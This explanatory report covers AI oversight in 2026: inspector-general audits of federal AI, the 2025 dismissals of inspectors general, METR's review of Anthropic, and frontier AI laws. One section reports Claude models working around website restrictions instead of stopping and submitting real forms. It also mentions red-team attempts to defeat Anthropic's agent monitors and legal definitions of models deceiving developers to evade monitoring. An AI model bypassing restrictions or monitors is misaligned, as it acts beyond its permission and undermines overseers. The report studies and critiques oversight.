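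The SBA's inspector general also considered what counts as high-impact AI. The agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans and had left it off its AI inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that managers did not consider the use high-impact, even though the model might flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The inventory must include pilots, so the agency should have listed the model even if an investigator would make the real decision or the pilot was small enough to be exempt from the minimum practices. The agency also had no finished AI strategy or generative AI policy, and had never convened its AI governance board.

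The agencies accepted the recommendations of all three inspectors general, which was fairly easy because most of the recommendations were for a policy, a process or a document. The Department of Agriculture promised to complete its fixes between June and December 2026. To keep its inventory current, it planned a checklist for every IT purchase, and its inspector general will accept a copy of the implemented checklist as evidence. A purchasing checklist will miss free accounts like those US investigators used for face recognition, and it may miss AI features that a supplier adds to software the department already owns.

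### What checking the files can establish

An audit of documents can show whether a responsible official approved a system, whether the agency knows what it is running and whether anyone could later reconstruct the tests. It also takes little enough work to cover a whole department. The Agriculture inspectors checked all 82 listed uses for authorisation, whereas the VA inspectors spent months on two chatbots. The result is hard to dispute, since inspectors are checking whether a signed authorisation exists.

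As with the Dutch audits, passing or failing does not show whether the software is good. The Agriculture inspectors reported weaknesses in control without identifying a data breach. Conversely, an agency might test a note-taking tool on clear recordings made in a quiet office, file excellent results and then install it in a noisy emergency department. The auditor would find every required document even though the tool was producing bad notes for doctors.

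The greater difficulty is that an audit of this kind starts from the agency's own classification. If an auditor had asked the VA for the high-impact paperwork on its chatbots, the department could have correctly replied that none was required. The Agriculture inspectors partly avoided this problem by choosing their eight cases from the descriptions in the inventory, regardless of how the department had classified them. But an entry describing a general office assistant would probably not have made anyone think of medical notes. The VA inspectors found the clinical prompts by looking at what staff were sharing with each other.

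An audit cannot always establish how well a system performs. In June 2026 the tax inspector general reported on chatbots that the IRS uses in collecting unpaid tax. The agency had no performance measures for the chatbots and its data were unreliable, so the auditors could not tell whether they worked well (Bramwell, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). The auditors recommended a process for measuring accuracy (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*). An inspector general who wants better evidence may have to run the tests, as the VA's inspector general could have done with the shared prompts.

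An agency may also have too few people to do the work its documents describe. GAO found that the IRS research group most involved in AI had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the seven practices that OMB requires for high-impact AI. An auditor who checked only for a policy on human oversight could pass a department that had nobody to carry it out.

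## The dismissal of US inspectors general in 2025

Three of the offices that criticised their agencies' handling of AI in 2026 had lost their inspectors general the year before. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, the Small Business Administration and other agencies, 17 in all by the count of Government Executive (2025). He gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate any of them.

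### Two sentences by email

The officials learned of their dismissal from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*, the lawsuit that followed. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Trump told reporters the next day that such removals were "a very common thing to do".

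Eight of the dismissed officials disputed that in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Storch, Missal and colleagues, 2025). Ronald Reagan was the last new president to dismiss inspectors general as a group. He removed 16 in 1981 and rehired five after criticism from both parties. Michael Missal had run the Veterans Affairs office since 2016 and Phyllis Fong the Agriculture office since 2002, so both had already served under Trump during his first term.

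In 2008 Congress required presidents to give 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general. In his first term, President Trump dismissed two inspectors general who had handled matters that led to his first impeachment. He gave the notice but cited only a general loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale" with case-specific reasons. President Biden followed the new rule in 2024 when he removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general after an investigation had found misconduct.

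If Trump had written to Congress on 24 January, the dismissals could have taken effect on 23 February. The inspectors general would have kept working until then, because the Act lets a president put them on leave during the notice period only if he certifies that their presence poses a threat. Members of Congress could have argued with him during that month but could not have blocked the dismissals.

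### The constitutional argument

The best case for the President came from Eric Soskin, whom he had just dismissed as the Transportation Department's inspector general. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, Soskin (2025) argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who answers to voters for how officials use it. He stressed how much of that power inspectors general hold. They subpoena private companies and command armed agents who can make arrests, and the health department's inspector general alone referred 2,754 matters to prosecutors in the 2024 fiscal year. Soskin reasoned that if the President cannot promptly remove such an official, no one the public elected is responsible for what the official does.

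On this view, the notice rule is worse than a requirement to show good cause, because it keeps an inspector general in office for a month even when there is good cause. Soskin cited a 1977 opinion in which the Justice Department's legal advisers, under President Carter, said that making a president explain such removals to Congress was an improper restriction. He thought the independence of inspectors general properly rested on a "tradition, founded in presidential respect rather than in law". Florida and 19 other states also supported the administration in a brief (State of Florida, 2025).

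The dismissed officials replied, in effect, that the rule does not take any power away from the President. He can remove an inspector general for any reason he is willing to put in writing, and Congress cannot veto the decision. They also described the job as more limited than Soskin did. Inspectors general do not make policy or prosecute anyone, and they report to Congress as well as to their agencies, so Congress has its own interest in knowing why one is removed.

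Soskin was persuasive about the powers of the office but less so about the duty to give reasons, because it is hard to see how explaining a dismissal stops a president from controlling his subordinates. The required month's notice is more open to constitutional challenge, since a president must leave an investigator he no longer trusts in charge of open cases during that time. The administration could have justified its choice of whom to dismiss without the constitutional argument, but it never gave a reason specific to Missal, Fong or any of the other plaintiffs.

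### A violation without a remedy

Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* reports that Judge Ana Reyes, in her ruling of 24 September 2025, found the violation of the Inspector General Act "obvious" and wrote that the officials "deserved better from their government". She did not reinstate them, because they had to show irreparable harm and she did not think losing 30 days in office qualified. Had she reinstated them, Trump could also have sent Congress the proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

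Reyes did not decide whether the Act itself is constitutional. She put that question and the matter of back pay on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in another case about dismissals.

Her reasoning exposes a flaw in the notice rule. Because the rule only delays a dismissal, a court can restore very little once the dismissal has happened. Members of Congress arguably lost more than the officials did, since they never got the month's notice in which to object, but they were not the plaintiffs. In 1981, before any notice rule existed, political pressure alone got five inspectors general their jobs back.

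### What the Supreme Court changed

The Supreme Court decided the other case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. Six justices held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection, without the good cause that a statute required. The Court overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

The decision strengthens the administration's position. If the President must be able to remove his subordinates at will, a court could easily conclude that making him wait a month is also too great a restriction. But the decision does not settle the inspectors general's case, because the law never required cause to dismiss them.

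The officials still have some room to argue that their work is not executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not fully define executive power, though it said that an agency exercises such power when it carries out a law against private parties. An audit of a department's own AI paperwork seems to fit that description less well than a subpoena to a software company, but the same inspector general conducts the audits and issues the subpoenas.

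The Court also left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior below the President, from dismissal. Agency heads appoint half of the statutory inspectors general, and these are presumably inferior officers. Writers for Lawfare argue that Congress can still protect such officials because a superior whom the President can dismiss can override their decisions. That argument applies poorly to inspectors general, because the 1978 Act generally forbids an agency's head to stop an audit. The independence the Act gives their audits therefore weakens the case for protecting their jobs. The Postal Service's inspector general, who has much stronger protection than most, may now be less secure too.

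Reyes had still not ruled on the merits by late July 2026, when both sides were preparing to ask for judgment without a trial. If the inspectors general win but she treats the missing notice as the only violation, back pay might be just about a month's salary each.

### Who replaced them

Between March and May 2025 Trump nominated new inspectors general for Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, Labor and the Small Business Administration. Other posts took far longer to fill. The law limits how long an acting official can hold a vacant inspector general post. GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported on 17 September 2026 that the Commerce Department had exceeded that limit. A second GAO notice the same day reported the same violation at the Education Department, whose dismissed inspector general was one of the eight who sued.

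Senate committees took up nominees for six inspector general posts in one week around the start of December 2026, including those at Education and State, whose inspectors general Trump had dismissed more than 22 months earlier. Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026) noted that Democrats would take control of the Senate in January 2027. One of the six nominees had co-written the chapter on managing the bureaucracy in Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term.

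The Inspector General Act requires presidents to choose inspectors general for integrity and professional ability, without regard to political affiliation. A nominee's writing about how to run the bureaucracy could count as relevant expertise, but it will also make readers slower to trust the nominee's report if it clears the administration. Acting inspectors general who hope for the permanent job have a reason not to annoy the White House.

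A less well-known protection in the 2022 law may have mattered more than the notice rule. When a post falls vacant, the inspector general's senior deputy takes over automatically, and the deputy must already have been working in the office. Removing an inspector general therefore doesn't let a president immediately put an outsider in charge of the auditors.

### The council's money

Soskin observed that inspectors general now write more for the public than for Congress, because the law requires them to post their reports online almost immediately. Many relied on their council, CIGIE, for their websites. In late September 2025, OMB told CIGIE that it would not release the council's money for the new financial year.

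The council's funding ran out at midnight on 1 October. Oversight.gov, its public library of more than 34,000 reports, went offline, as did many of the 28 inspector general sites it hosted. Government Executive reported in October 2025 that at least 15 of these sites were offline, while MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council* put the number at all 28. The unavailable pages included instructions for reporting fraud and abuse. Defense One (2025) found that one office had put up a replacement page with only hotline details.

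An OMB spokesperson said that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". This was a much more serious accusation than "changing priorities", but the spokesperson named no report or official. Withholding the council's money was also a poorly targeted response to misconduct, since the council investigates complaints against inspectors general.

The council had money available despite the government shutdown that began the same day. Tammy Hull, its acting chair, told lawmakers that the funds were in an account with no yearly expiry date, according to Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*. Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley, told OMB that any harm would be "solely due" to the office's own decision. Their letter also covered the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee. Senator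 Cantwell, a Democrat, later noted that OMB had released the money for another oversight committee and urged it to do the same for the council.

The Agriculture Department's and the tax service's inspectors general both lost their websites before publishing AI audits in 2026. Brookings' *As oversight weakens, protecting IRS data is essential* (2025) announced that the think tank's researchers had saved a copy of the tax inspector general's site. Offices could still send reports to Congress and their agencies during the blackout, but a journalist or rival auditor could look up what an office had said about a system two years earlier only if somebody had kept a copy.

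### Reviews that nobody opened

The AI reports of 2026 are good evidence that the dismissals did not silence these offices. The Agriculture auditors began their fieldwork about five months after Trump dismissed Fong, and the Veterans Affairs inspectors opened their chatbot review almost nine months after he dismissed Missal, so the reports were not left over from the previous leadership. While the White House was pressing agencies to adopt AI, both offices criticised their departments for moving too fast with it.

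However, both reviews mainly embarrassed department managers. An inspector general who fears dismissal can safely publish a report on missing security paperwork and still decide not to examine software that the President has personally promoted. That decision produces no report. Even when there is a report, readers cannot tell whether the office softened a recommendation out of caution or because the evidence was weak.

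The available figures point to less oversight overall. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, cited a finding by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation that studies the federal workforce, that inspector general offices in Cabinet departments had shrunk by an average of 19 per cent since the end of 2024. Fong's office had about 440 employees when she left, so a cut of that size would have removed about 84 of them. The average does not show how many auditors capable of examining AI have left, or how much of the decline resulted from the dismissals rather than from staff cuts across the government.

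Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, also described cancelled reports and deleted web pages. A cancelled report is easier to study than a review that nobody proposed, because the office has at least begun a file. In July 2026, however, an acting inspector general called it "the best time" to be in the profession because of the focus on fraud, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time"*. Both accounts could be right, because an office that moves its auditors to benefit-fraud cases may be busier than ever and have nobody left to check whether the fraud-detection software flags the wrong people.

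A researcher could look for the gap by checking what became of every review that each office had planned or open at the end of 2024. Suppose an office had listed 20 reviews and two years later had published 14, was still working on four and had dropped two. The two dropped reviews would be worth asking about, although offices also drop reviews for ordinary reasons. The check should cover at least two years. The Agriculture audit took about ten months from fieldwork to publication, so a review that an office decided against in early 2025 would not be noticeably missing until 2026.

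Reviews that were never listed are harder to find. To look for them, the researcher could check which of the 445 high-impact uses in the federal AI inventory any inspector general had examined. But if inspectors general did 20 such reviews a year, 425 uses would go unexamined that year, so the absence of any particular review would mean little. A pattern would be stronger evidence, for example if auditors regularly examined office chatbots but never the systems closest to the President's main policies. GAO offers a partial comparison because it works for Congress and audited AI at two of the same agencies in 2026.

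Congress could get better evidence by asking each office, in confidence, which reviews its staff had proposed and its managers had rejected, and why. It could then check the managers' answers against the staff's written proposals.

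## Outside review of Anthropic by METR in 2026

A US inspector general's office keeps its legal right to an agency's records even after a president dismisses the inspector general. METR, a nonprofit that reviewed the AI developer Anthropic several times in 2026, has no such right and sees only what the company agrees to show it. Even so, its staff spent eleven weeks that year studying internal data on Claude models that the public could not yet use. These models write software, use websites and increasingly help to build their successors.

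### Who pays METR and who lets it in

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether the companies that build the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, so no developer can close it by withholding money, which is how the White House budget office nearly closed the inspectors general's council in 2025.

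METR does accept free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when someone uses a model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. Access probably creates a stronger dependence, because an evaluator that loses a company's goodwill can still buy tokens but can't buy the company's internal records. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several developers, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had shaped the process. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them drop out without a public announcement.

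Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The last point is hard to dispute. The objection about close ties looks weaker since METR publicly criticised Anthropic in November, although METR still agreed with the company that the risk was low.

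METR's access to Anthropic varied during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report on whether its models might act against their developers' intentions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members received company equipment, desks and internal tools. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), adds that their access nearly matched that of Anthropic's risk staff and that the company could not veto publication.

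| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, published 20 October | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part (it redacted nothing) |
| Assessment of research speed, published 5 November | Internal data and staff, though Anthropic could decline requests | Redact any non-public information (it redacted a lot) |
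| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools | Require redaction of certain sensitive findings |

No law required Anthropic to admit METR, and mandatory audits of developers had not yet begun. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised "ongoing" access in September, and the company had signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside evaluators. Either side could presumably still end the arrangement. METR's main protection was that Anthropic would have to explain publicly why the evaluators had left.

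### Eleven weeks of internal data

In its November assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). If each model helps more than the last to build its successor, outside reviewers could fall steadily further behind.

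The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, and forecasts of a future model's performance. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Like the inspectors who reviewed the Veterans Affairs chatbots, METR relied on other people's measurements of the system.

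Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one whose result a program or another model can grade, such as fixing a bug so that the software passes its tests. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmark tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

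When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. These explanations have opposite implications for the estimate of 1.9, and the public figures are not enough to tell which is right.

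Internal access clearly helped by giving METR evidence from unreleased models that product launches would not have revealed. METR dated each model from the day when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including the newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

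METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

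Staff also voted by emoji in informal polls, and on average they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, having criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because people judge such things badly.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a doubling would require a figure of roughly this size. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding those methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, progress rises with the square root of labour,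 so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to about ten times. This matches the emoji poll, but a modest change in any of these assumptions would alter the result substantially.

### The evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. The redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Readers can examine the benchmark trend in some detail, but must largely trust METR on what caused it and whether it will continue.

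Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of how it sped up its research could help competitors do the same and add to the acceleration that worries METR. But the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said the details were commercially sensitive and acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

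METR saw the material that Anthropic redacted, whereas Australia's welfare departments had withheld documents from the ombudsman himself. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such disclosure prevents a company from quietly turning a critical review into a favourable one. It does not help with material that METR never received, since Anthropic could decline a request.

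A second reviewer could read the unredacted version in confidence and publish only whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Disagreement would be informative, because METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Either approach would give someone other than METR and Anthropic a chance to find a mistake without handing the details to competitors. But each extra reader adds a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026, though it believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

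### From the August report to the threshold

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough to use, and one section covers the danger of AI automating research. METR returned to this subject twice in six months. In May, it reviewed that section of the February report and found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

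Anthropic planned changes to the report in response to METR's review. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what it thought of the report as first received. Few of the government watchdogs' reviews preserve the agency's first attempt.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. But Brinsa quotes Anthropic as writing in the private version, which METR also read, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied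 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

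The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's own safety policy uses a doubling as its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI. METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a slow stretch for Anthropic, so a doubling from that baseline might not meet the policy's test. Cotra nevertheless read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

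In the first week of November, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published both reviews on 5 November.

The timing does not show that METR's work prompted the warning. Anthropic had been discussing its data with METR since August and had to review the assessment for redactions, so it knew at least some of the findings before the public did. But it also had its own forecasts, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose a significant risk. Because the threshold also covers expected progress, Anthropic could issue the warning without accepting that its July models had already crossed the threshold.

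Even a numerical threshold left this much room for argument. In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had warned that talk of "auditing" frontier developers was premature, because they seldom make standard claims that an outsider can verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. METR had to judge Anthropic's models against the company's own policy, whereas the lawyers who examined Robodebt could compare it with a statute.

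### The incidents that Anthropic reported itself

During the same weeks, Anthropic was also dealing with a problem outside the narrow subject of research speed. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the models had submitted real forms. In most cases, a model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

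The findings came from the company's own investigation of its tests and internal use. A developer is well placed to investigate because it can keep a record of what its models did. The owner of a website sees only an odd form submission, and so depends on the developer to notice the problem and report it. Suppose a model submits a false report through a public agency's website, and the agency learns the source only two months later. The developer needs better monitoring if it took most of that time to notice, or a reporting deadline if it noticed early but told the agency late.

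That spring, a METR staff member had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. These may have been unrelated to the forms that Claude submitted. But a test in which an outsider misbehaves on purpose to see whether anyone notices is much more likely to expose slow detection than a review of a written risk report.

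Anthropic responded by immediately suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reported that the company also planned better monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behaviour. Anthropic acted faster than the Department of Veterans Affairs, which gave itself until April 2027 to finish its chatbot safeguards. One drawback of the suspension is that a model may behave differently on an imitation website than on a real one. The suspension also covered only evaluations, although some of the unintended actions had happened in ordinary internal use.

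An embedded evaluator could read a random sample of Anthropic's records to check whether the company had found all the incidents. If one session in a thousand contained an unintended action, a sample of 3,000 sessions would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The evaluator could then look for it on Anthropic's list of incidents.

### How quickly a review goes out of date

METR also measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, which gives a rough idea of how soon a review needs repeating. It compares models with skilled people on the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model completes 90 per cent of the tasks that take a person one hour, 50 per cent of those that take ten hours and 15 per cent of those that take forty, its time horizon is ten hours.

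A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that older model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, but only 27 minutes if the model had to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

METR originally estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months among more recent models. The post warned that the measure covers only coding, which developers work on especially hard. The horizon may therefore grow more slowly in other kinds of work.

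If the faster pace held, the horizon roughly doubled between 15 July, the date of the models in Anthropic's August report, and 5 November, the date of METR's review of that report. At that pace, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years, the time between the Commonwealth Ombudsman's first two reports on Robodebt.

If METR finds that a company keeps poor records, that may remain true through several generations of models, but a finding that a model is safe because it cannot yet do something goes out of date much sooner. METR agreed in May that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. That evidence is of little use in assessing a model released six months later.

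The tests also become too easy as models improve, and METR says the capabilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 100 hours each and had three people complete every task to establish how long it takes. That would require 15,000 hours of skilled work, or about ten months for ten people. If the longest horizon started at 25 hours and doubled every 3.5 months, it would reach about 180 hours by then, and the new tasks would already be too short.

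## Laws and proposals for standing inspection of frontier AI developers

METR studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026 with Anthropic's permission. Under a standing inspection, reviewers would have a legal right to return, even if the company disliked their last report. The frontier AI laws of three American states do not give reviewers this right. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by letting a public authority demand documents and test the model.

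### What the four laws let outsiders see

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| What the government sees | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Documents on request, and the model |
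| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who chooses the auditor | No audit required | No audit required | The developer | The European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws share most of their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York rewrote its law in March to match California's more closely. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They cover catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or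 to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The laws would not cover software that wrongly stopped thousands of people's benefits.

California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they measure catastrophic risks and what they do about them. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check that it follows the framework. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the state's attorney general enforces the penalties, and employees can sue a company that retaliates against them for raising concerns. Whistleblowers are therefore one of the few ways for the state to learn that a company isn't following its framework. New York's law has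 no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

New York's advantage is a dedicated regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. The California agency in charge has no comparable power. Every three months, large developers must write and send the New York office a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. An earlier version of the law would have let the attorney general read each developer's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but the final version sends developers' reports to the new office.

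New York and Illinois define a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The forms that Claude models submitted to government websites in 2026 probably would not have qualified. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time.

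### The audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a company's auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted copies of whatever the company has published. But the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

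Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself, and can use them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The officials who decide whether to sue may therefore know less about a bad finding than the company does. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which never became law, would have let that state's attorney general see the unredacted report on request, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex.

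A bad finding can still lead to a fine, which the attorney general can seek when a company breaks its own framework. But the company writes that framework, and although the law lists the subjects it must cover, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. A company could therefore pass by promising little and doing only that. Australia's welfare agencies had a similar problem when they tested software against business rules that no longer matched the statute.

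Lawyers also describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it covers compliance with the Act's obligations, while Morrison Foerster writes that it covers only the framework requirements. The Senate's text supports the narrower reading, because it limits the audit to one section and puts the duty to report incidents in another. Under that reading, an auditor would review the company's plans for handling incidents but might not have to check whether it reported each one.

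### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can request access through an API or further technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

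If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the provider to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider that ignores such a request or refuses access. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while Illinois could seek at most $1 million for a first violation.

Those are stronger powers than most American inspectors general have over software, since the 1978 Act does not expressly let them test a live system. But under Article 92 the Commission opens an evaluation for a particular reason, which is more like an ombudsman's own-motion investigation than a yearly audit. The powers had been in force for only four months in December 2026, and using them requires staff who can test live systems.

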